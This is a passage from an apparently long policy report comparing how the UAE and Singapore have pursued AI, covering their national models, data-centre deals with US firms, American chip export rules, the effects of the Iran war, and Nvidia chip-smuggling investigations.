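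Deciding quickly doesn't help a small state get an export licence from Washington, and it can't replace the experience that engineers gain only by training one large model after another. A government that decides quickly can also more easily commit too much to one project. If Finland borrowed to build a one-gigawatt data centre, for example, it could still be paying for the chips after they were out of date. If a foreign developer paid for the site, the developer would bear most of that risk, but the state could still be left with new power lines and power stations that nobody else needed.

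## What have capital and central direction bought the UAE?

The United Arab Emirates has made the most determined attempt at frontier AI of the five small states. It has trained its own language models since 2022 and is now building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. It has more state capital than the other four, and fewer people with the power to block its plans.

### Who decides, and where the money and power come from

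Many important decisions go through Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. He controls G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the country's AI construction, according to a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). He also chairs both the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI strategy and MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded in 2024. MGX buys AI assets around the world, including shares in leading American developers.

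Two other institutions train models: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and the university MBZUAI. TII belongs to a government research council under Faisal Al Bannai. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also runs Mubadala, chairs MBZUAI's board. Both men sit on Tahnoun's council, as does G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. A project that needs researchers, money and a site can therefore get agreement from nearly everyone whose approval it needs in one meeting.

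Oil income funds projects through the wealth funds. State-backed investors finance G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, and government departments become customers. CNAS lists one such contract, for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion. The cloud runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Oracle data centre. The chips would cost perhaps $200 million, so most of the budget must pay for other things, presumably years of software and services.

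The state also plays a large role in electricity. A state company buys most of Abu Dhabi's power, and the state owns the Barakah nuclear plant, whose four reactors supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current national demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so Abu Dhabi would in effect need to add as much generation as Barakah provides, from gas, solar or more reactors. The first gigawatt would be much easier to supply because it is only about a twentieth of national demand.

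### Falcon, Jais and K2

Emirati developers have released three main families of models: Falcon from TII, Jais from G42 and MBZUAI, and K2 from MBZUAI (unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2). The compute estimates below use the same rule, based on parameters and tokens, as the estimate for South Korea's A.X K1. The lags are rough estimates from matching each model to an older one with similar test scores, often in the developer's own tests.

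| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Starting point | Estimated lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13 billion | 3×10^22 | From scratch | Two years or more |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8×10^24 | From scratch | Under a year |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | 5×10^23 | From scratch | About 18 months |
| Jais 70B | August 2024 | 70 billion | Small addition to Llama 2's | Meta's Llama 2 | Nearly two years |
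| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 3.7×10^24 | From scratch | A year or more |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Small addition to Qwen's | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | About a year in mathematics, more elsewhere |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | No reliable estimate | From scratch | Well over a year |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 5×10^24 | From scratch | 12 to 18 months |
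| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | Small addition to K2-V2's | MBZUAI's K2-V2 | 12 to 18 months |

Falcon 180B came closest to the frontier. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. TII placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task. GPT-4 was six months older and had used more than five times as much compute. To pass the strict test for building, Falcon 180B had to match the best model of September 2022, which was probably Google's PaLM or an early version of GPT-3.5. It beat PaLM in TII's tests. So the UAE probably built a frontier model once, as Israel's AI21 Labs had in 2021, although TII used little code in training and the model was weak at programming.

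TII then turned to much smaller models. Falcon 2, in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 had 10 billion. Falcon-H1 combines the standard design for language models with one that handles long texts with less computation. Its 34-billion-parameter version performed about as well as models twice its size from late 2024. TII trained that version on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as it had used to train Falcon 180B. In the twenty months between the releases of Falcon 180B and Falcon-H1, the leading developers' training compute had grown about fifteenfold. In January 2026 TII added Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons through problems step by step.

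These small models still do well in some rankings. Counterpoint Research rated the Middle East the most mature region for sovereign AI in the first half of 2026, with the UAE in the lead, and credited Falcon-H1, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. Such an index rewards a country for having and using its own model. It is a weak measure of distance from the frontier, since Falcon-H1 was already about a year old.

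Jais has the narrower purpose of working well in Arabic. Arabic text is scarce online, so the first version was trained on a mixture of 116 billion Arabic tokens, some of them repeated, and 279 billion tokens of English and code. Its developers trained it in California, on a supercomputer that G42 had built with the American chip company Cerebras. In their tests, it was the best open model in Arabic at the time. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they adapted Llama 2, which was cheaper, but they returned to training from scratch for Jais 2.

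MBZUAI has published more about how it builds its models than most developers. It released K2-65B's training data and code as well as its weights, so other researchers could retrace the whole process. K2 Think was less of a national achievement than its launch suggested. MBZUAI and G42 said it matched models more than twenty times its size, but they had built it on a Chinese model, and researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that about half the questions in one of the mathematics tests used to evaluate it had also been in its training data. K2 Think V2 is instead built on K2-V2, which MBZUAI trained itself.

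The five from-scratch runs with compute estimates in the table used about 1.3×10^25 operations in total, less than GPT-4 alone. A lack of money doesn't explain the low total. At $2 per chip-hour, K2-V2's run would have cost about $11 million. Staying within a year of the leaders would cost $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion a year, or 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of the UAE's GDP, and $3.6 billion is about the budget of the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud.

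American chip controls are part of the explanation. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Gulf officials who expected easier access to the best chips, which could have let companies such as G42 train frontier models. But Falcon and Jais show that Emirati developers could also use machines abroad. They had specialists too. MBZUAI employs many researchers who work on language, and its Institute of Foundation Models, which built K2, opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025. Despite its central direction, however, the UAE spread its effort over three families of models. The most likely reason is that its leaders preferred to spend their money buying shares in American developers and building data centres for them.

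### The bargain with Washington

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, and Donald Trump unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with American companies, and its capacity would eventually reach five gigawatts. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so the site could serve much of Asia and Africa with little network delay. Under the announced terms, only the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power.

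Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building through Khazna for OpenAI to use. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts it at $37.9 billion and concludes that G42 probably owns the chips. If so, G42 bears the risk that the chips lose value faster than OpenAI's rent pays for them, unless the contract shifts that risk to someone else.

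In return, the UAE accepted conditions on its money, its relations with China and the use of the chips.

As a condition of receiving American chips, the UAE invests a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth it receives, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Some of that money goes to Stargate's American data centres. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about a quarter of its GDP each year. Much of that must come from existing wealth funds or count investments they would have made anyway. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, held back export licences because the UAE had not finalised its investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

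The second condition was to cut AI ties with China. G42 had already started by removing Huawei's equipment as part of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. It also gave up its shares in Chinese technology companies, but these went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoun oversees. The state telecoms company, e&, still works with Huawei. Washington had accepted a separation from China that covered G42 but not the whole UAE.

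The third condition lets Americans watch how the chips are used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a "common operating picture", a system that G42 is piloting to record the work done on its clusters and show American officials who is using them. The embassy promises that the system will track every token and provide verification in real time. The State Department gave a more modest description in April 2026, saying that G42's secure computing environment was already operating and that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the common operating picture as an additional measure (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

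### Four steps to the chips

Chips arrived a year after the announcement. The first licences under the deal, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 responded by advertising its security measures. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* says G42 was to receive 20 per cent of later shipments to the UAE.

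In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved G42 to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors if it met strict security and reporting rules (Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)). At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is nearly 90,000, or about a third of what Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE to hold. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*.

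The largest change came on 10 July 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), some buyers in the UAE can import advanced AI chips without a licence:

| Buyer | Licence-free access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Yes, with no end date |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | Yes, with no end date |
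| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but officials intend to favour licence applications that involve it |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | No, unless the Commerce Secretary approves them |

G42 and Core42 can keep their access by becoming American companies before the deadline. Otherwise they must apply for approval again, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule doesn't list TII or MBZUAI, the country's two main model builders. They might qualify as government agencies, but the approval excludes organisations that merely receive government grants, so they may have a weaker claim to chips than OpenAI does.

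The rule also leaves some restrictions on China in place. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters still need a licence to supply a company in the UAE whose parent is Chinese. They also need one if they know the chips will train a Chinese customer's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training for a Chinese customer seems to fall outside that second restriction, so its effect depends heavily on how carefully cloud operators check their customers.

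G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The article observes that each of G42's concessions has secured only temporary permission.

### Are the first 200 megawatts running?

The buildings are ready, but there is no good evidence that the chips inside them are working. In December 2025 Al Mubarak promised that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The UAE's embassy in Washington still advertises 500 megawatts in 2026, which no one else seems to expect.

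In *UAE–US AI Campus*, Nagraj (2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings meant to supply the 200 megawatts were complete. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI had listed the site's working capacity as zero and forecast that both buildings would be operating by 1 December. That forecast is weak evidence because the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025.

Central direction got the project started quickly, with land clearing under way 25 days after the presidents' announcement. The buildings then took about 18 months, in the middle of the 14 to 21 months that is normal elsewhere. That is respectable for a country that came under missile attack during the work, but central direction did not make construction exceptionally fast. Chips and their licences would probably have limited the project's speed anyway.

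If the first phase holds the 253,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects, it could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about three months and K2-V2's in about a day. The UAE will soon have far more computing power on its territory than its own developers have ever used, but nearly all of it is for other users.

The UAE can already claim to host frontier AI because of Microsoft. The company's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country and used them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That equals about 7,000 H100s. It is debatable whether this meets the strict test, since a cloud company is running the models on the developers' behalf. Stargate UAE would clearly meet it once OpenAI used the site for a frontier model.

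### War damage and the redesign

In its war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war.

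Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus. The first phase would continue with some extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside the northern and north-eastern mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included interceptors and electronic jamming against drones, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect costs and timing.

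G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, since Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead, and a company with a $30 billion project has good reason not to discuss its weak points. Aleria, an Emirati affiliate of a conglomerate that Tahnoun chairs, has been more open about the change. It had considered building a single AI centre, but its chief executive told Essaid, in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, that it would now have to spread the work over several sites, mainly for security.

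Dispersal suits serving models better than training them. Any site with a copy of a model can answer customers' requests, and if one site goes down, another can take over. Training is harder to spread out because thousands of chips must exchange results many times a minute. Developers do train across distant buildings, but this takes expensive dedicated fibre and careful engineering. The redesign therefore makes Abu Dhabi more likely to serve models trained elsewhere. The new design will probably also cost more per gigawatt, which weakens one of the UAE's main attractions, cheap power and land on a single enormous site.

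The war has also changed what developers must consider when choosing a country. A small state has little territory separating its data centres from an enemy, and in the UAE the American presence that makes chips available also attracts missile attacks. Concrete and interceptors can reduce the danger to the buildings, but insurers and lenders will presumably charge for the remaining risk.

### Chips and weights in someone else's country

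American critics of the deal worried mostly about China. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) describes fears that chips could be shipped on from the UAE to China, or that Chinese users could reach them through the cloud. Smuggling is easier to detect because chips removed from a monitored building stop working there, while a customer who rents chips through a front company looks like any other unless someone checks who is behind the company.

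Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 passed technology to Huawei that helped improve two Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", and outsiders can't judge it without the underlying intelligence. The American government evidently didn't think the allegation serious enough to keep G42 from the chips in 2026, though it may explain why G42's permission expires and OpenAI's doesn't.

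A frontier model's weights are a more tempting target for thieves than the chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a single large disk, and a thief who copied a closed model of that size would have the product of billions of dollars of research. To serve customers from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must keep a copy of the weights there. It can encrypt the stored file, but the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. The newest processors decrypt them in protected memory that the data center's operator is not supposed to be able to read, but this protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In 2025, university researchers extracted secrets from protected servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

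The common operating picture is meant to show who uses the chips, so it may miss a technician who copies model weights from a server. The Biden administration wrote a rule requiring a licence to send the most capable closed weights abroad, but the Trump administration has not enforced it. Protecting the weights therefore depends largely on OpenAI and its partners, and on how far they trust staff whom the Emirati security services could pressure. Spreading the computing across more sites would make this harder, because each site that serves the model needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the companies another copy to protect.

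OpenAI could limit the danger by keeping its strongest models in the United States and running older ones in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would still get good AI services and rent, but it would not be hosting frontier models.

### Who depends on whom

Hosting could give the UAE leverage because American developers are short of computing power, and the UAE has capital, electricity and a government that approves projects quickly. Once billions of dollars of machines stand in Abu Dhabi, their users have something to lose if relations worsen. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) places the chip approvals in a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman has argued elsewhere that a Gulf aligned with American firms would help them outdo China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. If Washington needs that help, Gulf states can ask for something in return.

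The UAE gained much more access to chips. The Biden administration's global framework would have capped its imports, and scrapping the framework let it receive three or four times as many, according to a timeline from Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In 2026 the UAE moved from applying for individual licences to buying freely through approved companies.

But it is doubtful that data centres won those concessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) explained the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also eased controls on military equipment and on support for the UAE's drone programme. The document did mention the matching investments, as a commitment the UAE had reaffirmed. Still, the United States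 might have offered much the same to an ally with the same airbase and money but no AI campus.

The UAE's hold over OpenAI also looks weak in financial terms. A gigawatt of computing typically costs $8.5 billion a year, so the first 200 megawatts would provide about $1.7 billion worth a year, or 3 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. The full gigawatt is due around the start of 2028. Even if OpenAI's spending only doubled each year until then, the gigawatt would be about 4 per cent of it. Losing that much computing would hurt OpenAI, but the company could replace it.

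The UAE would find American chips much harder to replace, and it needs a steady supply of them because they improve so quickly. After four years, a cluster is competing with new ones that do about five times as much computing per dollar. An American president could therefore set the UAE back by refusing the next few shipments, without switching off anything in Abu Dhabi. CNAS argues more generally that a national data centre moves a country's dependence on American technology from one layer to another rather than ending it.

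The UAE also has some leverage over the United States. Washington wants Emirati investment and military cooperation, and suddenly cutting off the UAE would alarm other governments that buy American AI. This leverage protects the UAE against abrupt or arbitrary treatment, but it gives the country much less influence over what OpenAI trains or which models run in Abu Dhabi. So far, the deal has put more obligations on G42 than on any American developer.

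The deadline of 6 April 2027 will test whether G42 can keep its chip access without selling a majority to American companies. If it stays Emirati-owned, it must ask the Commerce Secretary to renew that access, and it can cite the monitoring, the investments and a half-built campus in support. If it sells, its chip supply should be safer, but the new owners would choose which models it trains, and later versions of Jais might no longer count as UAE-built.

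## What has Singapore gained by not racing?

Singapore's economy is about as large as the UAE's, and its government also has large state funds and can decide quickly, but it has chosen not to compete at the frontier. In May 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told an AI safety conference that Singapore "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the biggest investors in AI, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race*.

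For now, Singapore is staying out of the race by choice. Like the UAE, it could buy enough computing to stay within a year of the leaders for less than 1 per cent of its GDP in 2026, though at recent growth rates the cost would reach 2.5 to 5.5 per cent by 2028.

### From pilot projects to a National AI Council

The government began in 2017 by setting up AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore that funds research and trains engineers. The government's first national AI strategy, in 2019, chose five projects that did not need a large general-purpose model: planning freight, running municipal services, managing chronic disease, personalising school lessons and clearing travellers at the border.

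The second strategy came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. It aimed to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 and to secure more computing power. The main sums since 2017 are below, converted at 2026 exchange rates.

| Year | Programme | Public money | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI Singapore | S$150 million over five years | $115 million |
| 2023 | Language models for Southeast Asia | S$70 million over two years | $55 million |
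| 2024 | Computing power, training and industry | Over S$1 billion over five years | $780 million |
| 2025 | National research plan for 2026–2030, all fields | S$37 billion | $29 billion |
| 2026 | National plan for AI research | Over S$1 billion to 2030 | $780 million |

If the two S$1 billion programmes don't overlap, they total about $310 million a year. That is between a tenth and a fifth of the cost of the computing needed to stay within a year of the leaders, and much of the money goes to people and to helping companies.

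The 2026 budget moved AI policy closer to the top of government by creating a National AI Council under the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. It also launched national AI "missions" in finance, healthcare, advanced manufacturing, and connectivity and logistics, sectors that produce more than 40 per cent of GDP, according to GovInsider. One mission aims to catch scammers by having banks connect their information, since scammers can move a victim's money through several banks within minutes while each bank sees only its own part of the trail (Low (2026), in *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*). In October the government added three schemes to help companies use AI (Subhani (2026), in *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI*).

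### SEA-LION

Singapore does have its own family of language models, SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). AI Singapore makes them for eleven languages used in the region, including Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese and Khmer. Early American models were trained on very little text in these languages. They also split Thai or Burmese words into many more tokens than English ones, which made the models slower and more expensive to use in those languages.

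| Version | Release | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | From scratch | 3 and 7 billion |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| 3 | Late 2024 | Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion |
| 4 | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 | 27 billion |
| 4 | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | 32 billion |

AI Singapore trained the larger of the two original models on 980 billion tokens, using 256 Nvidia A100 chips for about three weeks. That took roughly 4×10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the total for Kimi K2.5, and renting the chips would have cost perhaps $200,000. A few months later Meta gave away Llama 3, which it had trained on fifteen times as much text. AI Singapore could get a much better model by continuing Llama's training on Southeast Asian text than by starting again. Matching Kimi K2.5 from scratch, experiments included,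 would have used up the programme's entire S$70 million.

AI Singapore gave mostly technical reasons for choosing Qwen, which drew attention because it looked like a move from American to Chinese technology. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, and a compressed version of the model AI Singapore built on it runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore also kept the version built on Google's Gemma. This fits Teo's June 2026 description of AI sovereignty as the freedom to choose technology by what it can do rather than by its origin (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)).

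To measure the models, AI Singapore built SEA-HELM, a set of tests adapted from one at Stanford. It covers language tasks such as translation and summarising, as well as grammar, knowledge of local culture, following instructions, and safety. Native speakers wrote or checked much of the material, so the tests catch errors that machine-translated English questions would miss. AI Singapore announced that the Qwen version came first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. That limit excludes the largest Chinese open-weight models, and AI Singapore both ran the tests and made the winning model.

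The best-known use of SEA-LION is in Indonesia, where the technology group GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat used it to build Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese. By 2025 people had downloaded SEA-LION roughly 200,000 times, though that figure includes curious researchers and automatic copies as well as working products. Judging by the sums involved, Singapore seems never to have tried to compete on computing power, although GovInsider suggests that it turned away from doing so after SEA-LION's success. No version of SEA-LION meets the strict test for building frontier AI.

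### Too little land and power

Singapore covers about 740 square kilometres and makes around 95 per cent of its electricity from imported natural gas. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres. Existing data centres were using about 7 per cent of national electricity by 2020. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and began awarding small amounts of capacity by competition, starting with a total of 80 megawatts for four winners. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more, and it has since reserved land on Jurong Island, its petrochemical centre, for a low-carbon data centre site of up to 700 megawatts.

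Singapore's more than 70 data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, not much more than the single cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. A developer could not get a gigawatt at one site in Singapore. Azil and Yap (2026), in *How Singapore can run the global AI race on its own terms*, argue that the shortage of space could become an asset if it pushes Singapore to design systems it can export. Exporting cooling systems or efficient software is plausible, but it would not bring large training clusters to Singapore.

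Much of the demand for data centres has gone to Johor, the Malaysian state about a kilometre away across a strait. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data centres running in 2021 and several hundred by 2025, with plans for several gigawatts. Companies can keep their managers, engineers and bankers in Singapore and their machines in Johor, where land is cheaper and the network delay to Singapore is at most a few thousandths of a second. Singapore gets some of the well-paid work, but Malaysia has legal control of the machines.

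### A place where both sides can work

Singapore tries to stay open to both American and Chinese companies. In its first competition for data-centre capacity, it chose Microsoft and Equinix from the United States, GDS from China, and a consortium of Australia's AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Google DeepMind has a laboratory in Singapore and OpenAI has an office there, while China's Moonshot AI sells to foreign customers through a Singapore company.

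A Singapore address can make it easier for a company founded in China to raise American money and win Western customers. The best-known case is Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. It relied heavily on other companies' models, including Claude. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. It then closed its Chinese offices and became a Singapore company, which let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI (China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)).

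Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In the spring of 2026 China's planning agency blocked the deal on national security grounds and ordered Meta to undo it. In June Meta cut off Manus staff from its internal data (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)), and in August Manus announced that it would be independent again.

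Neither the buyer nor the seller was legally a Chinese company. But the founders and the technology came from China, and Chinese advertisers bring Meta many billions of dollars a year, so Beijing could still put pressure on both. Other Chinese founders will probably conclude that moving to Singapore satisfies American investors but doesn't free them to sell to an American buyer.

### The Nvidia servers

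American suspicion has focused on chips. In the year to January 2025, 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers billed in Singapore. Critics in Congress took this as a sign of smuggling to China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January. A Singaporean minister replied that less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to the country. The rest of the 18 per cent came from products invoiced in Singapore but delivered elsewhere, a common practice among multinationals.

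Singapore's police allege that some of the trade involved deception. They say that between November 2023 and February 2025 managers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that Aperia's companies would be the end users of servers they bought (Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). The servers went on to Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that in November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two other firms had bought from an Aperia company. If each held eight AI chips, as such servers usually do, they contained about 7,300 chips, nearly five times as many as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. No court has ruled on the charges yet.

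The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Reselling an Nvidia server to China did not in itself break Singaporean law, but lying to the supplier about who would use it did. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendants made a false statement, and they need the supplier's records to do it.

That need has caused trouble with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. American officials began investigating it in 2024 (The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026), and Singapore's police opened a separate investigation in February 2025. The Singaporeans learned of the American interest only when inspectors from Washington visited Megaspeed that June. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice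 Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Super Micro cooperated little and that the US Justice Department and FBI gave limited help despite repeated requests. In February 2026 the police decided that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, let her leave, and barred her from returning.

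Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and its main business, renting out computing power, may well have been legal. Until November 2026 it was not illegal for data centres in this business to serve Chinese companies like Alibaba remotely, according to Garekar (2026), *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. American officials now dispute this for some past arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls their claims "contestable".

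### Washington's new rule

The case became a political crisis in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. American intelligence officials suspect her of having worked for China, which Beijing denies. Within days, the US Commerce Department required licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off including Singapore in the requirement several times, according to a Semafor report cited in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

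The rule took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts:

- **Shipments:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to the five countries, unless the buyer or user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States.
- **Remote access:** Anywhere in the world, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

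Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep supplying their Singapore sites, but Singaporean cloud companies, and presumably universities and government agencies, must apply for licences. Government agencies in the UAE do not need one. Singapore did not get the same treatment, despite having roughly 6,000 American companies and a long security partnership with Washington.

A week after announcing the rule, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. The next day the prime minister said that Singapore would not enforce American export controls but did not want companies to use the country as a conduit. The journalist Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that he also said the two governments were working out how America could "do its own enforcement". If that means American inspectors checking Singaporean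 data centres, it would resemble the monitoring that G42 accepted in Abu Dhabi, though Singapore is still seeking "trusted access" to chips for its companies.

### What the choice has bought

Singapore's clearest success is in using AI. Microsoft estimated that 61 per cent of the country's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, more than anywhere except the UAE, at 64 per cent. The United States was at 28 per cent. Adoption is lower among companies. In a government survey, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4 per cent in 2023 to about 15 per cent in 2024.

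These figures are hard to credit to Singapore's decision not to race, since the UAE, which is also small, rich and well connected, has raced and done slightly better. The comparison shows that a country can use AI heavily without building it, and that building AI probably adds little to how much a country uses it.

Companies have also brought AI business to Singapore. Micron is building a $7 billion plant there to package high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. Tan (2026), in *Who captures the value in Singapore’s S$37 billion frontier tech bet?*, sees Singapore as having hardware, capital, governance and talent in one place. Singapore has as many AI researchers per head as Switzerland, though in 2025 slightly more researchers left than arrived. But most of the leading firms are foreign, and Manus, the most famous AI start-up to call itself Singaporean, had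 already made its product when it moved there.

This is mostly skilful use of AI rather than influence over the frontier. Singapore builds its own models on weights from companies in California or Hangzhou, and Google decides what its laboratory there works on. When the US government rewrote its chip rules, Singapore had to ask afterwards how they would work. Singapore may have some influence through its safety diplomacy and its state investors' shares in American developers, but not through SEA-LION or the data centres.

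Defenders can reply that racing would have brought few lasting gains. Falcon 180B was near the frontier for only a few months, and the UAE now depends on Washington for chips too. Singapore avoided the expense of racing and can switch between foreign models as they improve. This works well as long as other countries keep their models available. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models for nearly three weeks. If the ban had lasted, Singapore would have had to fall back on open-weight models like the ones SEA-LION is built on, which are six to ten months behind the frontier but still closer to it than any model Singapore could have trained on its present budget.

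## What have public supercomputers achieved in Finland and Switzerland?

Singapore stopped training language models from scratch soon after its first attempt. Researchers in Finland and Switzerland went further, largely because their governments had already helped pay for two of the world's most powerful scientific computers. LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, is planned to operate from 2021 to 2027. Alps, in the Swiss city of Lugano, officially opened in September 2024.

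### How a scientific computer differs from a frontier cluster

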